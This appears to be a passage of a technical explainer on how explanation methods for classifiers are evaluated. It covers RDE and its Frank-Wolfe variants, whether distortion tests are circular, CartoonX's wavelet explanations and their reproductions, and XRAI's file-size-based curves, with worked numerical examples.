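The output of a ReLU is no longer Gaussian, but the method treats it as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance and passes it to the next layer. This is called assumed density filtering. The error can be considerable for a single unit. In the example just given, the assumed Gaussian places about a quarter of its probability below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative value.

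Macdonald and colleagues tried two versions. The diagonal version ignores correlations between the units of a layer, while the low-rank version approximates them using 30 patterns of joint variation taken from the training images. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in photographs, so the choice of version should matter more for STL-10 than for MNIST, and the two versions' heatmaps did differ more on STL-10.

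### The comparison of 2019

The paper compares RDE with LRP, gradient sensitivity, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, SHAP, LIME and Deep Taylor decomposition. Deep Taylor decomposition is a relative of LRP that derives its rules for redistributing relevance from a Taylor expansion of each unit. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and STL-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

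| | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers | VGG16, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Test accuracy | 99% | 93.5% |
| λ for RDE | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Images compared | 50 (5 per class) | 50 (5 per class) |
| Random samples per image | 512 | 64 |

For STL-10, Macdonald and colleagues retrained VGG16 and replaced its max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small region, with average pooling. An average is a weighted sum, so the rules above apply to it. They chose RDE's settings with a grid search on one image per dataset.

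This is the retention test described earlier. It starts from a completely random image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first, so with a good heatmap the distortion should fall after only a few pixels.

On MNIST, RDE's distortion fell fastest. Both versions gave similar heatmaps, and for an image of a six they marked an area near the top that separates a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, RDE's distortion fell fastest at low rates but was not the lowest at higher rates. The paper shows the curves without a table of values, so the size of RDE's lead is hard to state precisely. The sample of 50 images is also small.

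Macdonald and colleagues expected the result at high rates, because RDE highlights only a few pixels and they did not design it to rank the rest. The penalty λ‖s‖₁ pushes most pixels' scores to or near zero. Once the test has restored the pixels with clearly positive scores, the order of the rest carries little information, and the test breaks exact ties at random. For example, the mask (1, 0.78, 0, 0) gives c and d the same score, so the test restores d third half the time. That leaves a distortion of 0.02, so the average is 0.01, while an ordering with c third reaches 0. Most of the other heatmaps give graded scores to the pixels that RDE discards, so the test can use those scores to order them.

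Sorting by signed relevance scores may also have put some of the rival methods at a disadvantage. Methods such as LRP, LIME and SHAP can assign negative relevance, meaning evidence against the class. Macdonald and colleagues use only the ordering, which removes differences of scale but puts evidence against the class last. A heatmap can therefore do worse on the test even if it gets every contribution right. Suppose the score is 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4c, all three inputs equal 1, and each replaced input becomes 0 or 1 at random. A heatmap with the exact contributions ranks them a, b, c. Keeping a and b leaves a distortion of 0.08, but keeping a and c leaves only 0.045, because reproducing the score also requires the evidence against the class.

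### Fixing the number of retained pixels

The test compares methods at particular rates, but the sparsity of a mask found with a given λ depends on the outcome of the optimisation. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, remove this mismatch by dropping the penalty and minimising D(s) subject to the mask's entries summing to at most *k*.

Their optimiser is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Each step works as follows.

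1. Calculate the gradient of D, which gives the change in distortion for a small increase in each entry of the mask.
2. Build a target mask with 1 for the *k* pixels whose increase would reduce the distortion most, and 0 elsewhere. If fewer than *k* pixels would reduce it, the target has fewer ones.
3. Move the current mask part of the way towards the target.

A blend of two masks that meet the condition also meets it, so the algorithm never has to correct a mask that has become too large. In the four-input example with *k* = 2 and an initial mask of zeros, the gradient is −0.375 for a, −0.195 for b, −0.12 for c and 0 for d. The target is (1, 1, 0, 0), and a step of one half toward it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Further steps approach the best mask, (1, 0.86, 0.14, 0). Its entries sum to 2, but three of them are positive, so the condition limits the total amount retained but doesn't strictly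 limit the number of pixels.

The single-rate variant does this for one value of *k*, and its masks did badly at other rates. The three-input classifier 0.6·x₁x₂ + 0.4·x₃ from the discussion of pixel flipping shows why this can happen. The best single input to keep is x₃, with a distortion of 0.36, and the best pair is x₁ and x₂, with 0.16. Optimising the mask for *k* = 2 only minimises the distortion when both inputs are kept, so it doesn't take into account their order or whether either is useful alone. If a test uses this mask as a heatmap but keeps only one input, it keeps x₁ or x₂, the score falls to 0, and the distortion is 1.

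The multi-rate variant solves the problem for several values of *k* and combines the masks into one heatmap. Pixels that appear in the masks at both low and high rates score higher than pixels that appear only at high rates. This works well when the best small sets are subsets of the best larger ones. In the three-input example they are not, and averaging the masks for *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 equally gives all three inputs a score of 0.5, so the heatmap does not rank them.

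The ordering variant searches for the order of pixels with the lowest distortion, averaged over keeping the top one pixel, the top two and so on. In the three-input example, the order x₃, x₁, x₂ gives distortions of 0.36 and 0.36 for one and two retained inputs, while x₁, x₂, x₃ gives 1 and 0.16. The order starting with x₃ therefore has the lower average. To make the search continuous, the method represents an order as a square table with a single 1 in each row and column, and also allows weighted averages of such tables. Each Frank-Wolfe step then finds the order that is best according to the current gradient.

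This table grows quickly with the size of the image. For MNIST it has 784² (614,656) entries. An STL-10 photograph has 27,648 colour values at its original size, so its table would have more than 760 million entries. The multi-rate variant needs only one ordinary mask per rate.

In the ordering test, the multi-rate and ordering variants both beat standard RDE and the other baseline methods. RDE's weakness at high rates in 2019 could therefore plausibly be explained by tie-breaking and a poor match between the penalty and the test. The result also means that a claim about "RDE" has to state which rate or rates the optimiser used, because a single-rate mask may be the best explanation with exactly *k* pixels but a bad one with half as many.

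A comparison does not have to use the same pixel ranking at every rate. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over several levels of sparsity but lets a search method produce a separate explanation for each level. The search could then select x₃ when allowed one pixel, and x₁ and x₂ when allowed two. The reader gets several explanations that may contradict each other, which is awkward but describes such a classifier accurately.

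### Is the test circular?

RDE looks for masks that give low distortion under Gaussian noise, and the test measures that same distortion. None of the seven methods it was compared with in 2019 was designed to reduce it. The ordering variant matches the test even more closely, since the average it minimises is essentially the area under the curve used to score it. One could therefore argue that the experiments only show that a method scores better on a quantity it optimises.

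The charge is partly right, but RDE was not guaranteed to win, and at high rates on STL-10 it lost. RDE relaxes the set to a mask, estimates the distortion with a rough approximation, and may stop at a mask that is only locally the best. The test uses only the ordering of the mask and measures the real distortion with fresh random samples. RDE's success at low rates also shows that smaller sets are enough to preserve the classifiers' output than the rival heatmaps suggest. This holds however RDE found the sets, because any heatmap gives an upper bound on R.

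Macdonald and colleagues can also reply that they have defined relevance. They point out that the field had no formal definition of what makes an input relevant to a decision. If a relevant set is by definition a small set with low distortion, then minimising distortion is the whole task, and the comparison shows which method does it best. This is no more circular than measuring the length of a route from a planner that searches for the shortest one.

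In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask more generally why, if a score really represents the quality of an explanation, we shouldn't search directly for the explanation with the best score. They tried this on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, with a target that combined a deletion score and a sufficiency score. A search over word orderings reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods, and was slightly faster than LIME.

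But the reply depends entirely on the definition, which the comparison cannot support. Zhou and Shah note that one can turn any explanation method into a score, for example by measuring how close other explanations are to its own. LIME would then be the best method on the LIME score. RDE's win on distortion is more informative, because many people have independent reasons to care whether a few pixels preserve the output. But it is not evidence that Gaussian noise is the right replacement, that squared error is the right measure, or that sufficiency matters more than necessity. Kolek and colleagues, who themselves develop RDE, warn that off-distribution images, such as those made with noise, can corrupt an explanation.

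*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that scores of this type can improve without any change in the explanations they are supposed to evaluate. Its method raises a text classifier's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores by changing the classifier's confidence on partly deleted inputs, while the predictions and explanations for the original texts stay the same. Comprehensiveness measures the loss of confidence when the explanation is removed. In RDE, distortion similarly depends on how the classifier responds to noisy images it may never receive in use.

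### What an independent test needs

According to Zhou and Shah, a test is circular rather than independent unless it uses information that the method being tested could not optimise against. Measuring a classifier's accuracy meets this condition because researchers compare its predictions with labels it did not have. A distortion test needs only the image, the classifier and the replacement values, all of which are available to an explanation method.

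Scoring RDE with a different replacement, such as inpainting, is a partial check, because a mask that relies on a peculiarity of the network's response to Gaussian noise should then do worse. In a similar check, Zhou and Shah's search did well on several scores that it had not optimised. For example, removing words in the order it gave changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. However, these scores all assume that removing an important feature should change the output, so a method that shares this assumption can do well on all of them even if the assumption is wrong.

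In a stronger test, Zhou and Shah planted words that a classifier had to use to be accurate. They first replaced the reviews' labels with random ones, so that the original words could not predict them. They then inserted or changed words according to the new labels and trained a classifier on the result. For three of these tests, the table gives the target score on the original task and the share of planted words among the top-ranked ones. Higher is better for both.

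| Method | Target score | Sentence added for one label | Sentence added for both labels | Words replaced for both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the target score | 0.720 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.469 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
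| Random order | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Direct optimisation led clearly in only one of the three cases. In that case, deleting the planted sentence produces a text like those with the other label, so the planted answer closely matches what the score measures. When both labels have planted sentences, deletion does not turn one class into the other, and LIME did better. The simple gradient, which was almost useless on the target score, came close to the best method. The results are evidence against the suspicion that optimised explanations merely exploit the score, but a large lead on that score can disappear when the correct answer is set independently of it.

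The most direct counterpart for RDE is an experiment in Macdonald's 2020 paper, which writes a logical function as a neural network and checks which heatmap methods highlight the inputs that determine its value. The smallest sets of inputs sufficient to fix the output are known, so the test can compare each heatmap with the optimum, which the hardness theorems show is hard to compute for networks in general. The test also needs no assumption about how a network trained on photographs responds to noise. However, a small logical function has little in common with an image classifier.

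CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs images with questions about objects in them, so researchers can tell from the question where the relevant evidence should be. *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Samek worked on LRP, reports that LRP was among the best of eleven methods. The test does not measure output distortion, so it gives RDE no built-in advantage, but it assumes that a network that answers correctly relies on the object in question. Planted tests make that assumption safer because they leave the network few other ways to be accurate, though Zhou and Shah acknowledge that these tests can cover only the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to plant.

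## CartoonX: comparing wavelet and pixel explanations on ImageNet

The rate-distortion tests on MNIST and STL-10 measured sparsity by counting pixels. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduces CartoonX, which applies RDE to wavelet coefficients instead. The paper reports that on ImageNet photographs, CartoonX achieves lower distortion with fewer coefficients than other leading methods. But those methods rank pixels, so it is unclear whether their pixel counts are comparable to CartoonX's coefficient counts.

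### The discrete wavelet transform

A discrete wavelet transform rewrites an image as a small, coarse copy plus the details needed to restore the original. The simplest version is the Haar transform, which divides the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If a block has the values p and q in its top row and r and s in its bottom row, the transform computes four numbers:

- the average, (p + q + r + s)/4
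- the vertical detail, (p − q + r − s)/4, which compares left with right and so responds to vertical edges
- the horizontal detail, (p + q − r − s)/4, which compares top with bottom
- the diagonal detail, (p − q − r + s)/4, which compares the two diagonals.

The four pixels can be calculated from these four numbers, so no information is lost. For example, the four numbers add up to p. Textbooks usually multiply the numbers by constants, but this doesn't change which ones are zero.

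The averages form a copy of the image with half the width and half the height. Applying the same step to this copy gives details at a coarser scale and a smaller copy, and the user decides how often to repeat it. For example, take a 4 × 4 image in which every row is 8, 8, 8, 0, so that a bright area meets a dark strip on the right. Two rounds give these coefficients:

| Coefficients | Number | Values |
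|---|---|---|
| Fine vertical details | 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
| Fine horizontal and diagonal details | 8 | all 0 |
| Coarse vertical detail | 1 | 2 |
| Coarse horizontal and diagonal details | 2 | both 0 |
| Average of the whole image | 1 | 6 |

Twelve of the 16 pixels are non-zero, but only four of the 16 Haar coefficients are. If we keep only the average and the coarse vertical detail and set the rest to zero, every row becomes 8, 8, 4, 4. The bright area is still on the left, but the edge is blurred and in the wrong place. Adding back the two fine details restores the edge exactly.

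The saving grows with the size of the image. If a 256 × 256 image has one uniform area on each side of a straight vertical edge, only blocks that contain the edge have non-zero details. There are at most 128 of these blocks at the finest scale, 64 at the next, and so on down to one. With the overall average, that makes at most 256 non-zero coefficients for 65,536 pixels.

This is why wavelets suit piecewise smooth images, in which edges separate areas of slowly changing brightness. Kolek and colleagues call such images "cartoon-like", hence the name CartoonX. Where brightness changes gradually, Haar details are small but not zero. The Daubechies 3 wavelets used in CartoonX cover more pixels, and their details are zero wherever the brightness follows a straight line or a parabola. Fur, grass and other textures still need many fine coefficients, so photographs are only approximately sparse.

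A wavelet coefficient has both a position and a scale, whereas each wave in a Fourier transform extends over the whole image. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) argue in *One Wave To Explain Them All* that a wavelet explanation can therefore show both what kind of structure a classifier used and where it was. In their example, a network recognises an elephant by its trunk and ears, and the explanation separates their fine skin texture from their broader outlines.

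### How CartoonX works

CartoonX requires access to the classifier's gradients. The procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the image's wavelet transform with Daubechies 3 wavelets and five scales. Each coefficient has a value for each of the three colour channels, and the three values share one mask entry.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the image's coefficients at each scale.
3. Set all mask entries to 1, so that the mask retains the whole image.
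4. Draw 64 sets of Gaussian noise with the mean and standard deviation of each scale. Blend each set with the original coefficients according to the mask, convert the results into images, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Run the classifier on the 64 images, average the distortion, and add λ times the sum of the mask entries.
6. Adjust the mask slightly to reduce this total, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
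7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been 2,000 adjustments.
8. Multiply the mask by the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale version of the image, and convert the product back into pixels.

Optimising the mask takes 128,000 classifier runs per image. The optimiser, Adam, has a learning rate of 0.001 and changes a mask entry by roughly that much per step, so an entry that starts at 1 needs about 1,000 steps to reach 0.

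The noise has to match the scale because coarse coefficients of a photograph usually vary much more than fine ones. Noise of a single strength would either overwhelm the fine details or hardly disturb the coarse structure. When Kolek and colleagues used zeros instead of noise, the explanations looked much less meaningful to them. They also decided against inpainting because the inpainting model could restore the evidence the mask had left out.

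"Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers" gives the strength of the sparsity penalty as λk, where k is the number of mask entries, so the penalty equals λk times the average entry. It uses values of λk from 20 to 80 for CartoonX and from 3 to 20 for pixel RDE, its name for the original method. If distortion is the squared change in a class probability, it cannot exceed 1. With λk = 80, the penalty equals this maximum when the average mask entry is 1.25%. With λk = 3, the average would have to be 33%. These settings therefore penalize dense masks much more heavily in CartoonX than in pixel RDE.

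In their companion chapter on RDE, Kolek and colleagues set λ to 3 for CartoonX and 0.6 for pixel RDE, but they multiply the distortion by 100. The λ values in the two papers are therefore on different scales, which could mislead anyone trying to repeat the experiments.

### Reading the result

The explanation is a simplified picture. In one example, a network classifies a photograph as "sports car", and the CartoonX picture shows the car in detail but blurs an SUV and some dogs. A mask needs only a few coarse coefficients to fill a large area with blur, but many fine ones to show sharp edges. Kolek and colleagues therefore consider an object relevant only if the picture shows it in fine detail.

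This rule is too strict for a classifier that relies on the colour or brightness of a large area, such as water behind a duck. Coarse coefficients can carry that evidence, which would then appear as blur. The companion chapter gives a better rule, that bright, blurry regions are relevant at low resolution. It also warns that a black region can be relevant if it was black in the original, since the picture shows the mask multiplied by the image.

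CartoonX pictures can suggest why a network made a mistake. In one example, the network classified an image of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the man appears to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues say this may reveal an association between diapers, babies and the man's pose. But such examples depend on what the viewer sees, so they have the same weakness as other judgements by eye. Kolek and colleagues also ran a quantitative test, which doesn't depend on how the pictures look.

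### The test on 100 photographs

For this test, Kolek and colleagues computed explanations for 100 random ImageNet images and sorted the coefficients (wavelet weights for CartoonX, pixels for the other methods) by relevance. The published version of the paper compares CartoonX with pixel RDE, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, LRP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM.

The distortion here is the ℓ2 distance between the classifier's probabilities for the original and altered images, which is the square root of the summed squared changes over all classes. It can be nonzero even when the probability of the predicted class stays the same. For example, if the output changes from 60% dog and 40% cat to 60% dog and 40% fox, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57.

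The paper has three plots, all of which use Gaussian noise matched to the image as described above.

| Plot | Procedure | What a good explanation should do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Keep the most relevant coefficients and randomise the rest | Reduce distortion quickly at low rates | CartoonX's distortion fell fastest |
| Randomisation | Randomise the most relevant coefficients and keep the rest | Increase distortion quickly at first | CartoonX's distortion rose fastest |
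| Mask size | Compare finished masks for several values of λ | Combine low distortion with a small average mask entry | CartoonX did better than pixel RDE on both measures throughout |

The retention plot tests sufficiency, which CartoonX optimises directly, and it uses the same kind of noise as the optimisation. The result can therefore be criticised as circular, as already discussed for RDE. The randomisation plot is a more independent test because it tests necessity, which low distortion does not guarantee.

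The paper has no table of values for the curves, so the size of CartoonX's lead is hard to judge. The experiments use two classifiers, MobileNetV3-Small (67.7% accurate on ImageNet) and VGG16 (71.6%), but the description of the test does not specify which one produced the curves. It also omits the value of λ for the masks in the retention and randomisation plots, the number of noise samples used to measure distortion, and whether negative relevance scores counted as low relevance or were sorted by magnitude. Both λ and the treatment of negative scores can affect a method's position, as the STL-10 test showed.

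CartoonX is slow. Kolek and colleagues timed one 256 × 256 image on MobileNetV3-Small with an NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| CartoonX | 45.10 |
| Pixel RDE | 34.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 |

CartoonX took 94 times as long as Integrated Gradients, although these times are for 16 noise samples per step instead of 64. An earlier version of the paper gives 81.56 seconds for CartoonX and 70.53 seconds for pixel RDE. In both versions, CartoonX took about 11 seconds longer than pixel RDE.

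The compared methods also used very different amounts of computation. Integrated Gradients used 100 steps and SmoothGrad averaged only 10 noisy copies, while CartoonX ran the classifier 128,000 times. More copies might have improved SmoothGrad's heatmaps. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which uses Haar wavelets to explain classifiers of extremely large images, includes comparisons that match the number of classifier runs across methods.

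### Two attempts to reproduce the results

The journal *ReScience C* published two reproductions of CartoonX in July 2023. Dubbeldam, Eijpe and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX*, used the original program to generate explanations. The public repository contains the method and a notebook of examples, but they found no public code for the quantitative evaluation, so they had to write the code for the distortion tests themselves. Some settings were unclear from both the paper and the code, though the original authors clarified most of them when asked.

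Dubbeldam and colleagues reproduced most of the distortion results. Where their results did not match exactly, CartoonX still had lower distortion with fewer coefficients. Because they wrote the evaluation code independently, an error in the original code is unlikely to explain CartoonX's lower distortion. But they repeated the original design, so their results don't show whether it is fair to compare pixels with wavelet coefficients.

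They also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which to combine. The explanations were almost as good as those for the convolutional network. This supports the claim that CartoonX works with different types of classifier, provided they have gradients. Starting the optimiser from simple guesses at a good mask, instead of from all ones, did not make the method faster. The experiments took about 38.4 hours on a single graphics card of the same model Kolek and colleagues used.

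The other reproduction is by Taslimi, Foeng and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of 'CartoonX'*. In the abstract of their conference poster, they write that they verify the original paper's claims, including the claim of lower distortion. They give no figures there and describe no differences from the original results, so the abstract is much weaker support for the distortion claim than the results from Dubbeldam and colleagues.

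### A pixel and a wavelet coefficient are different units

A photograph has about as many wavelet coefficients as pixels, so 5% of either is a similar number. But some coefficients affect much more of the image than others. In a five-scale Haar transform, changing one of the coarsest coefficients changes a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and Daubechies wavelets spread even further. When the randomisation test replaces such a coefficient, it disturbs a whole region of the image, whereas replacing a pixel disturbs only that pixel. This difference could partly explain why distortion rises faster for CartoonX.

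Whether wavelet coefficients or pixels give a sparser explanation depends on the classifier. If a classifier outputs the average brightness of a 4 × 4 image, one Haar coefficient is enough to reproduce the output exactly, but a pixel explanation needs all 16 pixels. If it instead outputs the brightness of the top left pixel, a pixel explanation needs only that pixel, but a Haar explanation generally needs seven coefficients: the overall average, the three coarse details and the three fine details for that corner.

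Kolek and colleagues regard the choice of representation as part of the explanation. They illustrate this with a classifier of points in a plane whose output depends only on a point's direction from the centre. In polar coordinates, which describe a point by its angle and distance, keeping only the angle gives low distortion. In ordinary coordinates, neither the horizontal nor the vertical position is enough by itself. Polar coordinates therefore give a shorter and more useful explanation, and it is fair to prefer it.

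This is a good argument for explaining image classifiers in wavelets, but it doesn't show that CartoonX is better than the other methods at finding relevant coefficients. In the brightness example, every pixel matters equally, so even a perfect pixel heatmap would do worse than a Haar explanation with one coefficient. In their companion chapter, Kolek and colleagues expected CartoonX to have an "efficiency advantage" over pixel RDE because the wavelet transform already encodes natural images sparsely. So the result they expected comes at least partly from the representation.

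The two methods also use different noise. Pixel RDE gives each replaced pixel independent noise with the same mean and standard deviation, which produces fine-grained static. CartoonX matches the strength of its noise to the image's own variation at each scale, so fine details receive weaker noise than coarse structure. A CartoonX mask that keeps the coarse coefficients therefore leaves a blurred photograph with mild noise, while an equally sparse pixel mask leaves isolated pixels or small patches surrounded by strong static. The classifier may well recognise the blurred photograph more easily, whether or not the mask identified the evidence the classifier used.

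### Does the random ordering settle the matter?

Kolek and colleagues reply that a random ordering is not inherently more efficient in wavelets than in pixels. This check is sensible because, if the wavelet noise were so mild that almost any selection of coefficients preserved the output, random wavelet orderings would also have lower distortion than random pixel orderings. Their curves rule out that explanation for CartoonX's lead.

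However, a random selection doesn't use the main advantage of wavelets, which is that a few coefficients carry much more information than the rest. In a 256 × 256 image with five Haar scales, the coarse copy has 64 of the 65,536 coefficients, while the finest details have 49,152. A random 5% includes about three of the coarse 64 on average. Strong noise replaces the other 61, and most of the retained coefficients are fine details. The test could instead keep the coarse copy and all the details at the coarsest scale. These 256 coefficients are 0.4% of the total, but they give a 16 × 16 thumbnail of the image.

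The brightness example shows that random orderings can match exactly while the best orderings differ greatly. Suppose independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 4 is added to each replaced pixel. Replacing all 16 pixels then changes the average brightness with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise on the Haar average also has a standard deviation of 1. Distortion is the expected squared change in the output.

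| Coefficients retained | Random pixels | Random Haar coefficients | Best pixels | Best Haar coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *k* pixels retained, the distortion is (16 − *k*)/16 in any order. A random Haar ordering has the same average distortion because the one coefficient that matters is still missing with probability (16 − *k*)/16. A heatmap that ranks this coefficient first has zero distortion once a single coefficient is retained. The reply therefore addresses an advantage that every selection of wavelet coefficients would share, but not one that benefits only well-chosen selections, such as sparse explanations.

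### Comparing methods in the same representation

The mask-size plot comes closest to measuring the effect of the representation, because pixel RDE and CartoonX both optimise a mask. But the two methods differ in their noise as well as their representation. The plot also measures mask size by the average entry, so a mask that keeps a tenth of every coefficient counts as the same size as one that keeps a tenth of the coefficients in full and none of the rest.

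Testing how well CartoonX ranks wavelet coefficients would require other methods that rank the same coefficients. Kasmi and colleagues show that gradient methods can do this by treating the conversion from wavelet coefficients to pixels as an extra first layer of the classifier and calculating how the class score responds to each coefficient. They adapt SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in the same way. In the brightness example, the ordinary pixel gradient is 1/16 everywhere, so it gives no ranking. The gradient with respect to the Haar coefficients is 1 for the average and 0 for the other 15, which identifies the best explanation without optimising a mask.

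One could therefore compare CartoonX, wavelet SmoothGrad and wavelet Integrated Gradients by keeping the top 1% of wavelet coefficients according to each and replacing the rest with the same noise. Kasmi and colleagues focus instead on comparing their method with gradient-based ones, using the insertion score minus the deletion score, and report that it matches or outperforms them.

The same difficulty arises with other transforms. *Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2025) compares Fourier features with spatial ones in deletion tests and finds that the Fourier features consistently do better. A vision transformer remained highly confident even with 90% of the Fourier features removed, and the paper concludes that very few of them support the classifier's decisions. But photographs usually have most of their variation in a small share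 of their Fourier coefficients, so much of the scene could survive such a deletion regardless of the classifier.

A useful control would be to rank wavelet coefficients by their absolute size in the original image, using the standard scaling that the Haar example left out. This ranking would contain no information about the classifier. Kolek and colleagues point out that image compression works this way. If the transform preserves the sum of squares and zeros replace the discarded coefficients, keeping the largest ones minimises the error in the image. CartoonX is instead designed to minimise the error in the classifier's output. If it beat the size ranking under the same noise, the difference would show how much information about the classifier it adds beyond what makes the photograph compressible. The comparison methods listed in the paper do not include this ranking.

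## XRAI: measuring what is retained by compressed file size

Counts of pixels and counts of wavelet coefficients are hard to compare, as the CartoonX results showed. Compressed file size offers a common unit, because a tester can compress any partly restored image, whichever method chose what to keep. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that uses this unit, along with a heatmap method of the same name. Like insertion, the test starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant parts first, but it uses file size instead of the number of pixels to measure how much has been restored.

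### How XRAI ranks regions

XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on artificial two-pixel images in which any small change to either pixel destroyed the prediction. It sometimes gave one of the two pixels a relevance of zero, although the sum over both was correct. XRAI therefore ranks regions instead of single pixels:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour. Do this six times with different settings, so that the segments overlap and no single division decides the result.
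2. Discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels, so that they include the edges around them.
3. Compute Integrated Gradients from a black and a white baseline. With only a black baseline, black pixels would always score zero.
4. Starting from an empty mask, repeatedly add the segment that gives the most relevance per pixel, until the mask covers the image or no segments are left.

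The ranking is the order in which segments join the mask. A region can have negative relevance. In the paper's example, adding a cat to an empty image raises the "cat" output from about 0 to 1, and adding a dog then lowers it to 0.6. The dog's relevance sums to −0.4, so XRAI ranks it low.

### The two curves

To score a heatmap, the tester blurs the image and restores the original pixels in the top-ranked area. The tester then compresses the result with WebP, a lossless image format, and runs the classifier on it. Write x for the original image, y for the partly restored one, B for compressed file size and p for the probability of the class predicted for x. Each partly restored image gives two numbers:

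- the information level, B(y)/B(x)
- the softmax ratio, p(y)/p(x).

If the file shrinks from 120 kB to 30 kB and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the information level is 0.25 and the softmax ratio is 0.75. The tester repeats this for larger areas and many images, then sorts the results into bins by information level.

The accuracy information curve (AIC) shows the share of images in each bin that the classifier gets right. The softmax information curve (SIC) shows the median softmax ratio in each bin. Kapishnikov and colleagues call both "performance information curves" and score a method by the area under each curve, where a larger area is better.

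Neither curve measures distortion exactly. Like insertion, the softmax ratio rewards explanations that push the probability above its original value. Restoring only the cat in the example above gives a ratio of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The median also hides failures. If 60 images in a bin recover their full probability and 40 recover none, the median ratio is 1.

### The comparison on ImageNet

Kapishnikov and colleagues used ImageNet validation images and two classifiers, ResNet50-V2 and Inception. Their comparison included an edge detector and a random order.

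| Method | SIC, ResNet50 | AIC, ResNet50 | SIC, Inception | AIC, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
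| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

Grad-CAM has a higher SIC area than XRAI on ResNet50, and XRAI's lead in AIC area is only 0.001 there and 0.003 on Inception, although the paper describes XRAI as outperforming all other methods. These two region-based methods lead the rest by much more. On ResNet50, the edge detector has a higher AIC area than the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, so a heatmap can score fairly well on this test without containing any information about the classifier.

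### Equal numbers of pixels, different file sizes

Lossless formats such as PNG and WebP predict each pixel from its neighbours and store the errors, as *Reflections on Shannon Information* (2016) explains. Smooth areas therefore take fewer bytes to store than areas with sudden changes.

A simple codec (a program that compresses images) shows how much this can matter. It reads each row from left to right and compares each pixel with the one before it, or with grey at the start of a row. It uses 1 bit if the two are equal and 9 bits if they differ. The original is an 8 × 8 grey image with a white 6 × 6 square in the middle, and for simplicity the blurred version is plain grey. One heatmap restores a 4 × 4 block inside the square. Another restores 16 pixels scattered over the square, with no two next to each other in the same row.

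| Image | Pixels restored | Changes along the rows | Bits | Information level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0.4 |
| Compact block | 16 | 8 | 128 | 0.8 |
| Scattered pixels | 16 | 32 | 320 | 2.0 |
| Original | 64 | 12 | 160 | 1.0 |

Both heatmaps restore 16 pixels, but the scattered pixels need two and a half times as many bits as the block and twice as many as the complete original image.

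This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the class probability is 0.7 with the compact block and 0.8 with the scattered pixels, so the scattered heatmap is better at 16 pixels. But 128 bits are enough for only four scattered pixels, and if those give a probability of 0.3, the compact heatmap is better at 128 bits.

Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size partly because, they argue, counting pixels heavily penalises methods that produce connected regions, since a grainy heatmap with the same number of pixels can span much more of the image. They also point out that a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur, even if both contain equally many pixels.

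### What file size leaves unsettled

File size depends on the codec as well as the image. *Reflections on Shannon Information* notes that mirroring or rotating an image changes its compressed size, although its information content should stay the same. Dividing by the file size of the original image probably removes some of this effect, but the relative file sizes of grainy and compact selections may still differ between codecs.

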